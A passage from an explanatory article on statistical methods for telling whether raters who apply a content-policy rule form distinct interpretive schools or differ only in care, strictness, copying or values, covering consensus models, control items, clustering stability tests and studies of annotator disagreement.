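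The rule can also fail in the other direction. Sampling error increases the second eigenvalue. So does putting ones on the diagonal, which would lower the ratio at c = 1/4 from 3 to 2.6 for two schools of five. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) calculated the ratio for eight datasets on subjects such as state capitals, trivia, art and whether lesions were malignant. The ratios ranged from 2.62 to 10.26. Four were below 3, although the paper says that most were above it. Three of those four were about state capitals or trivia, where rival readings of the question are unlikely to explain the low ratio. A model with a single key still performed well on datasets below 3.

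A more thorough approach is to fit models with different numbers of keys. According to Anders and colleagues, Anders and Batchelder extended the theory to several keys in 2012 for data with two possible answers, and their own paper extends it to several keys for continuous answers. Each person belongs to one group, and each group has its own key. To choose the number of keys, Anders and colleagues generate 500 artificial datasets from each fitted model and check whether the eigenvalues follow the same pattern as in the real data.

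They tried this on simulated answers from three groups of 20 people to 30 questions. Models with one or two keys couldn't reproduce the three large eigenvalues. The model with three keys could, and it put all 60 people in the right group. A model with four keys also reproduced them, but put nobody in its fourth group. Anders and colleagues report that the method can recover groups of as few as six people when there are 30 questions. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) developed a further version for groups with incompatible beliefs.

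Once the model had given the simulated raters a key, their errors were independent, so any agreement that the key didn't explain could only come from another key. Real raters' errors may not be independent in this way.

### Careless raters who agree with one another

Tian and Zhu warned that colluding workers would defeat their model, and the agreement arithmetic has the same weakness. Even without colluding, raters can fail to be independent in several ordinary ways.

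**Always giving the same label.** Suppose a quarter of the items are violations under the key and some raters mark every item "complies". These raters match the key on 75% of items and agree with careful raters on 70%. They agree with one another on every item, whereas raters with the same accuracy but independent errors would agree on 62.5%. By raw agreement, they form a tighter group than any interpretive school in the examples above.

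The right correction for chance helps. Suppose two raters ignore the items and each marks a random 95% of them "complies". They agree on 90.5% of items. Romney and colleagues' correction assumes that people guess evenly between the labels, so it would give each of these raters a D of 0.9, higher than that of the careful raters. Cohen's kappa uses the raters' own label rates and gives 0. Romney and colleagues pointed out that covariance, which measures whether two people's answers vary together, also avoids the problem. But if both raters mark every item "complies", kappa is undefined, as alpha was for some of Lo and Basile's pairs.

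Copying can raise agreement between careless raters without making them more accurate. Suppose two careless raters each match the key 70% of the time. If one copies the other's label on about 57% of items, chosen at random, and labels the rest independently, the pair will agree 82% of the time, as two careful raters would. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because the copied labels vary together.

Raters who share a shortcut, such as "mark every response that contains a digit", have a key just as raters who follow reading B do, because the model treats a key as just a list of labels. If they follow the shortcut with 90% accuracy and it gives a different label from reading A on a quarter of the items, they produce the same figures as the school of reading B above: 82% agreement within the group, 66% across groups, a second factor and a ratio of 3. Collecting more labels of the same kind would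 only make these figures more precise.

If several people paste the items into one chatbot and submit its answers, they are in effect one reader filling several rows of the matrix. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives an idea of how alike such rows can be. In its experiments, each of two language models answered 310 scenarios for each of 20 countries, using four personas per country. The paper applied the three-to-one rule to each set of four personas, and all 20 sets passed with both models. For the two models, the median ratios were 23.3 and 22.2, and pairs of personas agreed on about 95% and 94% of scenarios.

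The paper takes this as evidence that the personas share a coherent consensus, which was the point of the check. But the four personas share one model's training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four people who answered separately. The result shows that rows from a common source pass the consensus test very easily. It doesn't show how many human raters use a chatbot, and the personas weren't careless.

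Raters may have copied their labels from a chatbot that applied the provision sensibly. Their labels then reflect a reading of the provision, but ten such raters add no more support for that reading than one.

### How control items expose carelessness

A rater's reading can't explain a wrong answer on a control item. In the running example, a careful rater with reading B should get 90% of the controls right and a careless rater 70%. With 20 controls and a pass mark of 16, about 96% of careful raters would pass, but so would 24% of careless ones. With 40 controls and a pass mark of 33, about 96% of careful raters would pass, compared with 6% of careless ones. Three or four attention checks are far too few to judge an individual, though fewer checks per person are enough to estimate a group's average.

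The choice of controls determines which habits they catch. Half should be violations, so that raters who always give the same label score only 50%. To catch a shortcut, the controls must also include cases where the cue gives the wrong answer. For the medical provision, one control could be a response that contains only a helpline's phone number, which has digits but is not a violation. Another could tell a particular user to take "two tablets each morning". This has no digits, but it violates the provision under both readings because it is tailored to one person and states an amount. A rater who scans for digits will get both controls wrong, and a rater with reading B will get both right. However, the researcher has to think of the shortcut in advance. If the cue happens to match the correct answer throughout the control set, raters who rely on it will look careful.

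Copied labels are harder to catch, because people who copy a careful rater or a good chatbot will pass the controls if their source does. Shared mistakes may still reveal the copying. Under the theory of Romney and colleagues, two independent people's answers are correlated, but their errors, scored against the right key, are not. Two independent raters who each get 10% of 40 controls wrong will make the same mistake on 0.4 of them on average, and on four or more in fewer than one pair in 1,000. Two people who submit the answers of one chatbot with the same error rate will share about four mistakes. No defensible reading of the rule produces errors on controls, so a group that shares many of them probably has something else in common, such as a source. This check can't detect copying from a source that makes no errors on the controls.

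People who answer independently sometimes give the same wrong answer. Most of the 41 students wrongly agreed that Burton played Spartacus, and the consensus method marked that answer as correct. A control with a popular wrong answer will make honest raters look as if they had copied, so shared errors across many controls are better evidence of copying than a shared error on one.

Repeating items is another way to detect random carelessness, and it works even for a rater whose reading no one else shares. If errors are independent each time, a careless rater in the example would agree with their own earlier labels 58% of the time and a careful one 82%, whichever key they follow. Romney and colleagues describe a study by Boster, who asked Aguaruna informants to name manioc plants in a garden. Those who agreed most with the group also agreed most with themselves when he asked again. Repetition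 doesn't detect raters who use a shortcut or give every item the same label, since they are perfectly consistent.

Controls also depend on the researcher's judgment about which readings are defensible. If Tian and Zhu had used the 65 human-like drawings as a control, they would have rejected people who had probably read "human" differently. A researcher who overlooks a defensible reading of a provision can make the same mistake and remove the school that the study was meant to find. One sign of this is a group that fails the same few controls and passes all the others. The researcher should reread those items before excluding anyone. Attentive raters who share a mistake could also produce this pattern, and the researcher can't tell from the controls which explanation is right.

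## How is a grouping of raters tested for stability?

K-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, even when the data contain none. Suppose 60 raters share one reading of a provision and differ only in strictness. The most lenient finds a violation in 10% of items, the strictest in 50%, and the others are spread evenly between them. If a researcher runs k-means on these rates, it will split the raters into a strict half and a lenient half when asked for two groups, and into five bands of strictness when asked for five.

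Researchers can check whether groups are more than slices of this kind by repeating the grouping on other items or raters, testing the groups on items not used to form them, simulating raters who all read the rule the same way, or changing the algorithm. Each check needs a way to score a grouping or compare it with another.

### Scores for groups

The silhouette measures how well separated the groups are. For each rater, let a be the average distance to the other members of the rater's own group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The rater's silhouette is

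(b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

and the score for the grouping is the average over all raters. It runs from −1 to 1, and some researchers treat 0.5 as the threshold for moderately separated groups.

That threshold is a poor guide here. If two interpretive schools have answer keys that differ on a quarter of the items, and members match their own school's key 90% of the time, raters disagree on 18% of items within a school and 34% across schools. With distance measured as the share of items on which two raters disagree, the silhouette is (0.34 − 0.18) / 0.34 = 0.47. It drops to 0.15 if the keys differ on one item in twenty. Points spread evenly along a line, with no gaps, score 0.63 when cut into two equal pieces and 0.53 when cut into nineteen. Two real schools can therefore fail the threshold while slices of a continuous range pass it. Scores like this one also favour clusters of certain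 shapes. *Selecting the Number of Clusters $K$ with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) points out that most of them combine distances within and between clusters, which builds in an assumption about what a cluster looks like.

The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same raters. The plain Rand index is the share of rater pairs that both groupings treat alike, by putting the two raters together both times or apart both times. The adjusted version subtracts what random groupings of the same sizes would reach:

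adjusted Rand = (Rand − expected Rand) / (1 − expected Rand).

Suppose one grouping splits ten raters into two groups of five, and a second moves one rater to the other group. Of the 45 pairs of raters, 36 are together in both groupings or apart in both, so the Rand index is 0.80. Random groupings of these sizes would average 0.50, so the adjusted index is 0.60. In a small panel, moving one rater lowers the index a lot.

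### Repeating the grouping

Stability is the degree to which the same groups return when the data or the method changes. *Clustering Stability*, von Luxburg's (2010) overview of the theory, defines instability as the expected distance between the groupings an algorithm produces from two samples of the same source. In practice researchers have only one dataset, so they make many altered copies of it, for instance by leaving out a random part or adding noise. They then group each copy and average the differences between the results. Small alterations prove little because they produce the same groups every time, but large ones can destroy the groups the researcher is looking for. Von Luxburg says this trade-off is hard to quantify.

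A researcher can test a grouping's stability by resampling either the items or the raters in the label matrix and grouping the raters again. For items, the bootstrap draws at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original. Each new set contains about 63% of the original items, some of them more than once. Bootstrap stability is the average adjusted Rand index between the original groups and the groups from, say, 200 such sets. Drawing raters with replacement works less well, because a rater who appears twice is at distance 0 from their own copy, which creates a false tight pair. Leaving out a random fifth of the raters each time avoids this.

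Another check is to form the groups using half the items and measure agreement on the other half. The second half is needed because a search for raters who agree will find some who agreed by luck, as may have happened with the five crowd workers Bhardwaj and colleagues selected for the word "fair". If everyone follows one key with 90% accuracy, raters will agree on 82% of the second half whether or not they are in the same group, even if the groups looked distinct on the first half. If the groups are the two schools above, agreement will be 82% within each school and 66% across them.

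The researcher should check agreement within each group separately, because a split between careful and careless raters under one key also reappears on new items. Only the low agreement among the careless raters, 58% in the earlier example, shows that the groups differ in care.

Differences in strictness also persist on new items. Suppose the 60 raters from the opening example each label two separate random sets of 190 items, and a researcher splits them into a strict half and a lenient half on each set. About 9% of the raters would change halves between the two sets, and the adjusted Rand index would be about 0.66. That is fairly stable for two groups with no boundary between them. Nearly all the raters who switch would have violation rates close to 30%, the middle of the range, so it helps to record both the overall score and how often each rater changes groups.

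### Can the wrong number of groups be stable?

Researchers often choose the number of groups, k, by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the most stable grouping. Von Luxburg shows why this can fail, starting with an ideal version of k-means that always finds the best solution. As the number of raters grows, this algorithm becomes perfectly stable whenever one solution is better than all the others, whether or not k is right. It remains unstable only when several solutions are equally good, which usually means the data are symmetrical.

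For example, suppose schools A and B differ on 10% of items, and school C differs from both on 40%. With k set to 2, the ideal algorithm puts A and B together every time, so the result is stable even though there are three schools. If all three schools were instead the same size and equally far apart, which is rare in real data, merging any two would be equally good. Different samples would then lead to different mergers, and two runs would match only about a third of the time.

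Ordinary k-means starts from random centres and can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Von Luxburg argues that this makes stability more useful. If the data have two well-separated clusters and k is 3, the algorithm must split one of them, and under the conditions she describes it splits each about half the time. She concludes that too large a k tends to give unstable groups, the correct k gives stable ones, and too small a k can give either. These results hold only for compact, well-separated clusters, and only when there are about ten of them rather than a hundred. Researchers have proved them only for simple cases.

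Other assessments are harsher. *Clustering is Easy When ....What?* (2015) describes the theoretical results on using stability to choose k as "mainly negative". *Selecting the Number of Clusters $K$ with a Stability Trade-off* interprets the same work as showing that, for k-means, stability can generally detect a wrong k only when there are too many clusters.

The main question in testing for interpretive schools is usually whether there are two groups or one. Stability is poorly suited to answering it, because a single group containing everyone is stable by definition and the procedure therefore starts at two groups (k = 2). Unstable groups are good evidence against a claimed set of schools, but stable groups are much weaker evidence for it, since groups divided by strictness or care are also stable.

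Instability also tends to rise with k even in data without clusters. Some researchers correct for this by dividing the instability by that of artificial data without clusters. Von Luxburg reports that in her experience this correction often makes no difference, though she did not study it thoroughly.

### Simulating raters who share one key

Researchers can also use artificial data to test directly whether there is only one group. *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering* (2015) explains that ordinary resampling cannot do this because, if the real data contain clusters, random draws from them will contain the same clusters and won't show what data without clusters would look like. The paper proposes simulating data from a null model, which has no clusters but reproduces the other features of the data.

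For raters and a provision, a natural null model has one answer key. The test would go as follows:

1. Estimate the key from all the labels, for example with Dawid and Skene's model.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they find a violation when the key has one, and how often they find one when it doesn't. These two rates capture accuracy and strictness.
3. Simulate a label for every cell that is filled in the real matrix, and leave the gaps where they are.
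4. Group the simulated raters exactly as before, including any search for the best k, and record a score such as agreement within the smaller group on held-out items.
5. Repeat this many times and count how often a simulation scores at least as high as the real data.

If 12 of 999 simulations reach the real score, the p-value is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.013. Each simulation must repeat the search for k because choosing the best of many scores raises the score even when the data contain no real groups. Anders and colleagues used the same principle when they compared real eigenvalues with those from artificial datasets.

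This test can detect a minority school. If the schools were unequal in size, the model would treat the majority's key as the truth and estimate that the minority raters are 70% accurate. The simulated minority raters would then make errors independently, so they would agree with one another on only 58% of items, compared with 82% for the real minority.

A simpler null model shuffles each item's labels among the raters who labelled it. This keeps the number of violation labels on every item but breaks the link between a rater's labels on different items. It therefore removes any consistent differences in how careful or strict raters are, so the real data can score higher on stability than the shuffled data even if every rater reads the rule the same way.

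The one-key model can also be too simple. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) explains that a non-significant result means the data contain no evidence of real clustering. The meaning of a significant result depends on whether the null model describes the data as well as any model without clusters could.

Suppose half the responses are hard to label because they mention a dose only at the end of a long paragraph. Careless raters mislabel 60% of these and careful raters mislabel 20%, while both groups label the easy ones correctly. Average accuracy is still 70% for careless raters and 90% for careful ones. But careless raters agree with one another on 76% of items, while the model that spreads their errors evenly predicts 58%. They agree with careful raters on only 72%, so they look like a second school, although they have only overlooked the same doses. A null model that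 gives each item its own difficulty would reproduce this pattern, so the real data would no longer stand out.

### How many items do two raters share?

Any of these tests can fail because the raters have too few items in common. If two raters each label 190 random items out of 3,000, they share about 190 × 190 / 3,000 = 12. The standard error of an agreement rate of 0.66 is then

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 12) ≈ 0.14.

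The gap in agreement between pairs from the same school (0.82) and pairs from different schools (0.66) is only slightly larger than that. With twelve shared items per pair, about one time in four a pair from different schools will agree at least as often as a pair from the same school.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many shared items, so each rater would have to label twice as many items in total. Giving everyone the same 190 items lowers the standard error to 0.034 without adding to each rater's work, but the study then covers 190 items instead of 3,000.

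Many datasets have far less overlap than this example. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, give figures for three, from which we can estimate how many texts two average raters would share if the assignments were random:

| Dataset | Raters | Texts | Average labels per rater | Expected shared texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
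| Irony | 74 | 2,884 | 192 | 12.8 |
| Toxicity of tweets | 334 | 1,309 | 35 | 0.9 |
| Offensiveness of tweets | 819 | 9,814 | 60 | 0.4 |

In Lo and Basile's irony data, the true average is nearer ten. The estimate is higher because a random assignment would have given some texts many more raters than the usual five. In the other two datasets, two average raters would usually share one text or none, though a few people labelled far more than the average. It is hardly possible to compare raters pair by pair with data like these.

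Groups of raters are easier to compare than pairs. A rater who shares twelve items with each of twenty members of a school provides 240 comparisons. These aren't independent, because they all include the same rater's labels, but their average varies much less than a single pair's agreement. Sparse data can therefore be enough to test two groups specified in advance, even when it isn't enough to discover the groups.

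### Clusters of learned embeddings

Another way to handle sparse data is to train a model to predict each rater's labels and then cluster its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent its inputs. *Voices in a Crowd* did this with two datasets. In one, 784 crowd workers judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. In the other, 398 people said whether they agreed with statements about global warming. The researchers trained six kinds of model, giving them the text and an identifier for the rater but no information about the rater's politics or education.

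They clustered the embeddings with k-means, and tried between 2 and 19 clusters to find the highest silhouette. They did this with the full embeddings and after reducing the number of dimensions in two ways, with principal component analysis (PCA) and with UMAP, a method that can bend and stretch the space. Then they compared the clusters with the raters' politics and education. They called a cluster "prototypical" if its mix of labels differed from the whole dataset's by more than 10 percentage points. Their best model gave these results:

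| Data | Reduction | Clusters | Silhouette | Prototypical, politics | Prototypical, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News bias | None | 19 | 0.01 | 21.1% | 15.8% |
| News bias | PCA | 19 | 0.54 | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| News bias | UMAP | 19 | 0.53 | 36.8% | 21.1% |
| Global warming | None | 18 | 0.02 | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Global warming | PCA | 19 | 0.34 | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Global warming | UMAP | 15 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 19.8% |

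The rise in the silhouette from 0.01 to above 0.5 looks impressive, but it could happen with or without real groups. Suppose two real groups are four standard deviations apart in one dimension, and 500 other dimensions contain only noise. The noise makes everyone almost equally distant from everyone else, so the silhouette is about 0.01. Keeping only the useful dimension raises it to about 0.7. But if that dimension contained only an even spread of points, the silhouette would still be 0.53 with 19 clusters. (Points spread evenly over a square and cut into quarters score about 0.4, so the result in two dimensions depends on how they are spread.)

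The researchers tried reducing the data to as many as 40 dimensions and kept two because that gave the best results. They also chose the number of clusters that maximised the silhouette score. In the news data, nine of the 18 combinations of model and reduction ended at 19 clusters, the maximum allowed. Running the same search on simulated raters with one key would show how much of the score comes from the search.

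A model can evidently get a high silhouette score after UMAP without having learned much about how people label. On the news data, one of the weaker models predicted labels poorly, with an F1 score of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the best model. Its embeddings all pointed in practically the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 1.00, yet its silhouette score after UMAP was 0.49.

Changing the clustering algorithm also changed the result. For the best model with UMAP on the news data, k-means gave 19 clusters with a silhouette of 0.53. A Gaussian mixture model, which allows clusters of different shapes, gave five with a silhouette of 0.00, and HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions, gave five with 0.04. The silhouette tends to be higher for compact clusters like those k-means produces, so the low scores don't prove the other two algorithms were wrong. But if the data had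 19 distinct clusters, it would be surprising for both to find five.

With another model, HDBSCAN produced 862 clusters from the 784 raters. The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.71, and the raters within each one all had the same politics and education, which happens easily when clusters are very small.

Each embedding represents one person's response to one text, so there can be more clusters than raters, and the same person may be in several. A cluster need not contain people who agree. In the news data, one cluster included the same sentence twice, labelled biased by one person and unbiased by another. The researchers inspected the clusters formed after PCA and found that they mostly followed the raters' identifiers or the similarity of the sentences. They acknowledge that the identifiers may have been an easier signal for the model to learn than the raters' behaviour.

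Republicans gave 66% of the responses in one global-warming cluster but made up 21.2% of the raters. The researchers chose their examples from a single clustering run to illustrate what the method can find, so the figure isn't typical. A few prolific raters could also produce a skew like this. Shuffling the political labels among the raters and counting the prototypical clusters again would show how many arise by chance.

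*Voices in a Crowd* describes its clusters as "adequately robust", but the evidence is mainly silhouette and similar scores. To test whether the clusters correspond to groups of people, a researcher could split the texts in half and check whether each person's responses are distributed over the clusters similarly in both halves.

### What similar embeddings have in common

Mokhberian and colleagues gave each rater a single embedding, which keeps one person from being in several clusters. Training moved two raters' embeddings closer together when the raters gave a text the same label and further apart when they disagreed. To see what the embeddings captured, the researchers added 16 synthetic raters to each of the three datasets. Eight always gave the majority label, and the other eight always gave a different one. Each synthetic rater labelled an eighth of the texts.

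In a two-dimensional plot, the two sets of synthetic raters were clearly separated, and the real raters were also arranged by how often they agreed with the majority. The researchers conclude that similarity to the majority significantly influences the embeddings.

This makes interpretive schools harder to find. If the embeddings mostly capture distance from the majority, they may place a careless rater next to a careful rater with a minority reading. A harder test would add two sets of synthetic raters who disagree with the majority equally often but on different items. Mokhberian and colleagues say their work doesn't address the difference between noise and genuine disagreement.

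On the irony data, the embeddings also did little to improve predictions of individual raters' labels. The average F1 score per rater was 59.7, compared with 58.6 for a model that ignored who the rater was. This gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Groups based on these embeddings would have weak support even if they looked distinct.

Chen and colleagues' study of label explanations provides better evidence that raters have lasting habits. Their classifier recognised raters far more reliably from averages over fifty responses than from single responses. They trained it on 250 items and tested it on 250 others, so it couldn't succeed by remembering items. They also shuffled the raters' identities within each item 5,000 times, and the real differences in writing style were much larger than those found after shuffling.

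These checks show that individual raters are consistent, but not whether they form groups. Each of the four raters in that dataset could be recognised from fifty responses, but no two were especially close, as Cohen's kappa for the six pairs ranged only from 0.31 to 0.41. An algorithm set to produce two groups would still have divided them.

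## When is a shared pattern of labels a rival reading of the rule?

The same group of raters can reappear on new items and pass every control without sharing a distinct reading of the rule. Its members may instead share a mistake, a stricter standard, a set of values or knowledge that the other raters lack. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five people judged how well simplified legal sentences preserved the legal meaning of the originals. Their scores generally fell into two groups, one of three raters and one of two. The paper suggests that expertise may explain the split, because it lets raters infer context and case law.

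A researcher can choose between these explanations by finding the items the groups label differently, writing down each group's reading of the provision, and using it to predict that group's labels on new items. The researcher can then check whether the provision's text supports each reading and whether the same raters fall into the same groups on other provisions.

### From dividing items to a stated reading

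Suppose ten attentive raters apply the rule against "specific medical advice" to 200 new responses and form two stable groups of five. For each response, the researcher compares how many raters in each group labeled it a violation. If all ten followed one answer key with 90% accuracy and made independent errors, the two counts would differ by three or more on about one response in 100. The researcher would therefore expect about two such responses out of 200, and fifteen would need an explanation.

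Suppose all fifteen advise a particular user on diet, exercise or sleep, and only one group marks them as violations. The researcher can then state a narrow reading, in which "medical" covers only drugs and procedures, and a broad one, in which it covers anything to do with health. Each statement should be clear enough for someone who has never seen the labels to apply it.

Any fifteen responses have something in common, so a description of what they share, written afterwards, is weak evidence of a rival reading until it predicts labels on new responses. The new responses should be ones on which the two readings differ. If the readings differ on only one response in twenty, the narrow reading would correctly predict 95% of the labels of a broad reader who made no errors.

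People often don't notice that they use a word differently from others, so asking raters what they take the word to mean may not reveal the difference. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. When the same question came up again, people repeated their answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. On most questions, people expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, however many actually did. Similarity is vaguer than most rules, so raters applying a provision would probably agree more often. Still, a rater's assurance that a provision is clear is weak evidence that others read it the same way.

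Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, developed a way to infer each rater's rule from their labels. They record which of several hundred concepts, such as drugs or weapons, appear in each text, then fit a simple model to one rater's labels. One version of the model lists combinations of concepts, where any one combination is enough for the rater to call a text unsafe.

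They tested two versions on five AI models that had labelled two safety datasets. The inferred rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the labels on new texts. The abstract reports accuracy of over 80%, but only five of the 20 results for these AI raters were above 80%.

Oesterling and colleagues also edited texts to remove the concepts that had led a rule to predict "unsafe", then checked whether the rater's label changed too. The rule's prediction matched the rater's label on most of the edited texts, though some edits only added a disclaimer. Edits are a stronger test than new texts because they can separate a concept from others that usually appear with it. For the medical provision, a researcher could take a response that tells a user to walk half an hour a day to ease his back pain, and change the purpose to sightseeing. Broad readers should then stop marking it as a violation.

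### Nested and crossing patterns

When one group's violations all lie within another's, a nested pattern, the groups may read the rule differently or differ only in strictness. Raters who read "medical" broadly mark everything that narrow readers mark, plus the advice on diet, exercise and sleep. Raters who were just stricter would also mark everything the other group marks and more. The workers who counted no humans among Tian and Zhu's drawings probably read "human" more narrowly than the rest, but their zeros alone could equally reflect a higher bar for calling something human.

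Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, explain the pattern with the word "sport". If everyone judges activities by how strenuous they are, some people will accept both hiking and darts as sports, some only hiking, and some neither. Nobody will accept darts and reject hiking, except by mistake. Everyone then ranks the activities in the same order, and people differ only in their cut-off. But people who judge by rules and competition will accept darts more readily than hiking, which reverses the order.

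Their model gives the probability of a "yes" as

P(yes) = F(α(β − θ)),

where β is how well the item meets a group's criterion, θ is the person's cut-off, α is how sharply answers change around the cut-off, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Everyone in a group shares the same values of β, but each person has their own θ. The model adds a second group when one order of items doesn't describe everyone well. Verheyen and Storms applied it to 250 students' judgments of 24 items in each of eight categories, and found two groups in at least four of the categories.

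A broad and a narrow reading fit a single order, so a model like this will tend to treat them as different cut-offs. To separate the two explanations, the data need items that are mild but clearly covered by the broad reading, and borderline items that both readings cover:

| New response | If the groups read "medical" differently | If one group is stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Tells one user to eat an apple with breakfast to help her digestion | Only the broad readers mark it | Both groups probably pass it |
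| Hints to one user that people with his rash often ask for a stronger cream | The groups mark it about equally often | The stricter group marks it more often |

If the groups divide on both kinds of response, they probably differ in both reading and strictness.

*ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily researchers can mistake strictness for a difference in interpretation. Seven trained students judged whether each of 620 posts and comments from a debating forum was a story. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 across all seven. Clustering the students by pairwise agreement gave two groups, with kappas of 0.50 and 0.61. The researchers then ranked the students by how often they used the "story" label, and found the same ranking in two random halves of the data. They concluded that the disagreement reflected stable differences in perspective rather than random error.

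The ranking is good evidence against random error, but seven people who shared one definition of a story and differed only in how strictly they applied it would also keep the same ranking. The higher kappas within the groups add little evidence of rival readings, because the clustering grouped students by their agreement. A more informative test would be whether each group labelled comments as stories that the other group rejected.

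In a crossing pattern, each group marks something that the other passes. For example, "specific" in the medical provision can mean tailored to one person (reading A) or stating an amount (reading B). A rater with reading A marks a named cream recommended for one user's rash and passes a general answer about the usual dose of ibuprofen, while a rater with reading B does the opposite. A difference in strictness alone can't explain this, so crossing patterns are stronger evidence of rival readings than nested ones.

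The groups' overall violation rates don't show how much they cross. If the first group marks x items that the second passes, and the second marks y items that the first passes, their totals differ by x − y, which can be the same whether y is small or large. Suppose two groups labelled the same 100 texts and had the rates of Lo and Basile's irony groups, 17% and 44%. The second group might mark all 17 of the first group's texts and 27 more, in which case they don't cross at all. Or it might mark 40 texts that the first passes, while the first marks 13 that it passes. But if two groups mark the same number of items and not the same items, they must cross.

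Errors also produce crossings. Suppose a strict and a lenient rater share a reading and each make independent errors on 10% of items. On items they should label alike, about 9% of the time the lenient rater will mark an item that the strict one passes. With majority votes from five raters in each group, this happens less than 1% of the time, so a researcher should look for crossings between the groups' majorities rather than between individuals.

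When each of two groups is stricter than the other on some items, a difference in overall strictness can't explain the pattern, but a difference in values or a mistake shared within a group still could. Oesterling and colleagues instructed one AI rater to treat weapons content as safe and another to treat drug content as safe, and their method recovered the difference from the labels. Someone who saw only those labels, and not the instructions, could explain them by rival readings of a rule about dangerous goods, different views about drugs and weapons, or two faulty copies of the rule.

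### What does the text support?

Checking the text helps identify shared mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues compared individual raters' inferred rules with a rule inferred from safety experts' labels. For each of 350 conversations with a chatbot, 123 people had judged whether the chatbot's response was safe. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe when the user was harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. A third pattern was to mark follow-up questions about harmful topics as unsafe.

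The researchers call the first pattern a misunderstanding of the task and the other two signs of ambiguity in the policy. This difference isn't visible in the inferred rules, which all list features that go with an "unsafe" label, so the researchers had to compare each pattern with the instructions. The instructions covered the chatbot's response, which rules out judging the user, but they didn't specify whether changing the subject was good enough.

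Both readings of "medical" have some support in ordinary usage, since doctors prescribe drugs and also tell patients to exercise. A reading that limits "medical" to surgery would have none. But people who judge what a text supports have preferences of their own. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2022) reports that when people read statutes and applied them to simple cases, their judgments of what the words meant were hard to separate from the policies they favoured. Asking them how an ordinary reader would interpret the text helped to produce answers distinct from their own preferences. Anyone assessing a proposed reading of a provision could be asked the same question.

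Raters' values are most likely to matter where the rule leaves a gap. Röttger and colleagues point out that raters must then use their own judgment. In their hate speech experiment, one group of raters answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. One of these groups had detailed guidelines, and the other had a definition that required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

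Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters giving their own view did, and the posts that divided one group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that people with little guidance fall back on their own views even when asked to apply a rule.

That is plausible, but some posts may be hard to judge under either question. The researchers chose 200 posts because three earlier raters had disagreed on them. It is also slightly uncertain how much of the high agreement in the group with detailed guidelines came from the guidelines, because that group's prompt also included an instruction to disregard personal feelings, which the published prompt for the short-definition group does not contain.

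Different people answered the two questions, so the experiment can't show which raters substituted their own view for the rule. A study of interpretive schools could ask the same raters both questions. A rater who thinks assistants should explain drug doses freely, but still marks a response that gives a dose as a violation, is probably applying something other than her preference. If a rater's compliance labels match her preferences even where the rule's text clearly supports the opposite label, values are the better explanation. When the text and her preference agree, her labels can't show which one she followed.

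### Do the same raters stay together on other provisions?

If the same groups of raters don't appear on other provisions, the wording of the provision that split them is a likely cause. Groups that persist across all provisions more likely reflect strictness or values. Suppose ten raters split five and five on the medical provision, and again on a provision about copyright. If the two splits were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of an exact match, so repeated matches across unrelated provisions would suggest a difference between the raters themselves.

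This check also helps with nested patterns. A generally strict rater should find more violations under most provisions. If one group finds more violations than the other only under the medical provision, its members are probably not strict in general. They may read "medical" more broadly, or require less before they call advice "specific".

Researchers can separate strictness from values by including a rule that requires something as well as one that forbids something. Suppose one provision forbids specific medical advice and another requires the assistant to give emergency information when a user may be in danger. A strict rater tends to find more violations of both. A rater who wants people to have medical information tends to find fewer violations of the ban and more of the duty.

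There are exceptions in both directions. A value can matter for only one provision, so a split that appears nowhere else may still have nothing to do with the wording. And a general way of reading can produce rival interpretations of many provisions. A profile in the study by Chen and colleagues describes a rater who chose "neutral" unless the text clearly supported or contradicted a claim, and who did not rely on outside knowledge. Raters with this habit might read most clauses literally, while others read them by their purpose. The two groups would disagree on many provisions, and each disagreement could still be about what the text means.

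Courts have similar lasting divisions. In *Arguing with Friends*, Baude and Doerfler (2018) argue that judges should give significant weight to disagreement from people who share their basic interpretive approach. On their view, textualists should hesitate before disagreeing with other textualists, but their disagreement with pragmatists is "old news". Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule had proposed giving presumptive weight to every other judge's vote, whatever that judge's method.

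If Baude and Doerfler are right, and the same holds for raters, a split between two groups that always disagree is weak evidence about any one clause. A split among raters who usually agree is more informative. But groups that always disagree can also split over a clause that really does allow both readings, and a developer who wants everyone to apply it the same way will still have to rewrite it.

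Researchers also need to know how often raters change groups when the provision stays the same. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) had 60 students judge items in six categories, such as "sports" and "weapons used for hunting", and repeat the task about a month later. A model like that of Verheyen and Storms placed each student in one of two groups for each category. Between sessions, 73% of students changed groups in at least one category.

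That figure understates how stable the groups were. Across the six categories, there were 67 changes out of 360 placements, or about 19%. Some of these changes may be errors in placing people, since each category had only 20 to 24 items. Others may come from people who have more than one meaning available and use different ones on different days, as Verheyen and colleagues conclude. So we should expect some people to change groups from one provision to another, even if a lasting trait causes both splits.

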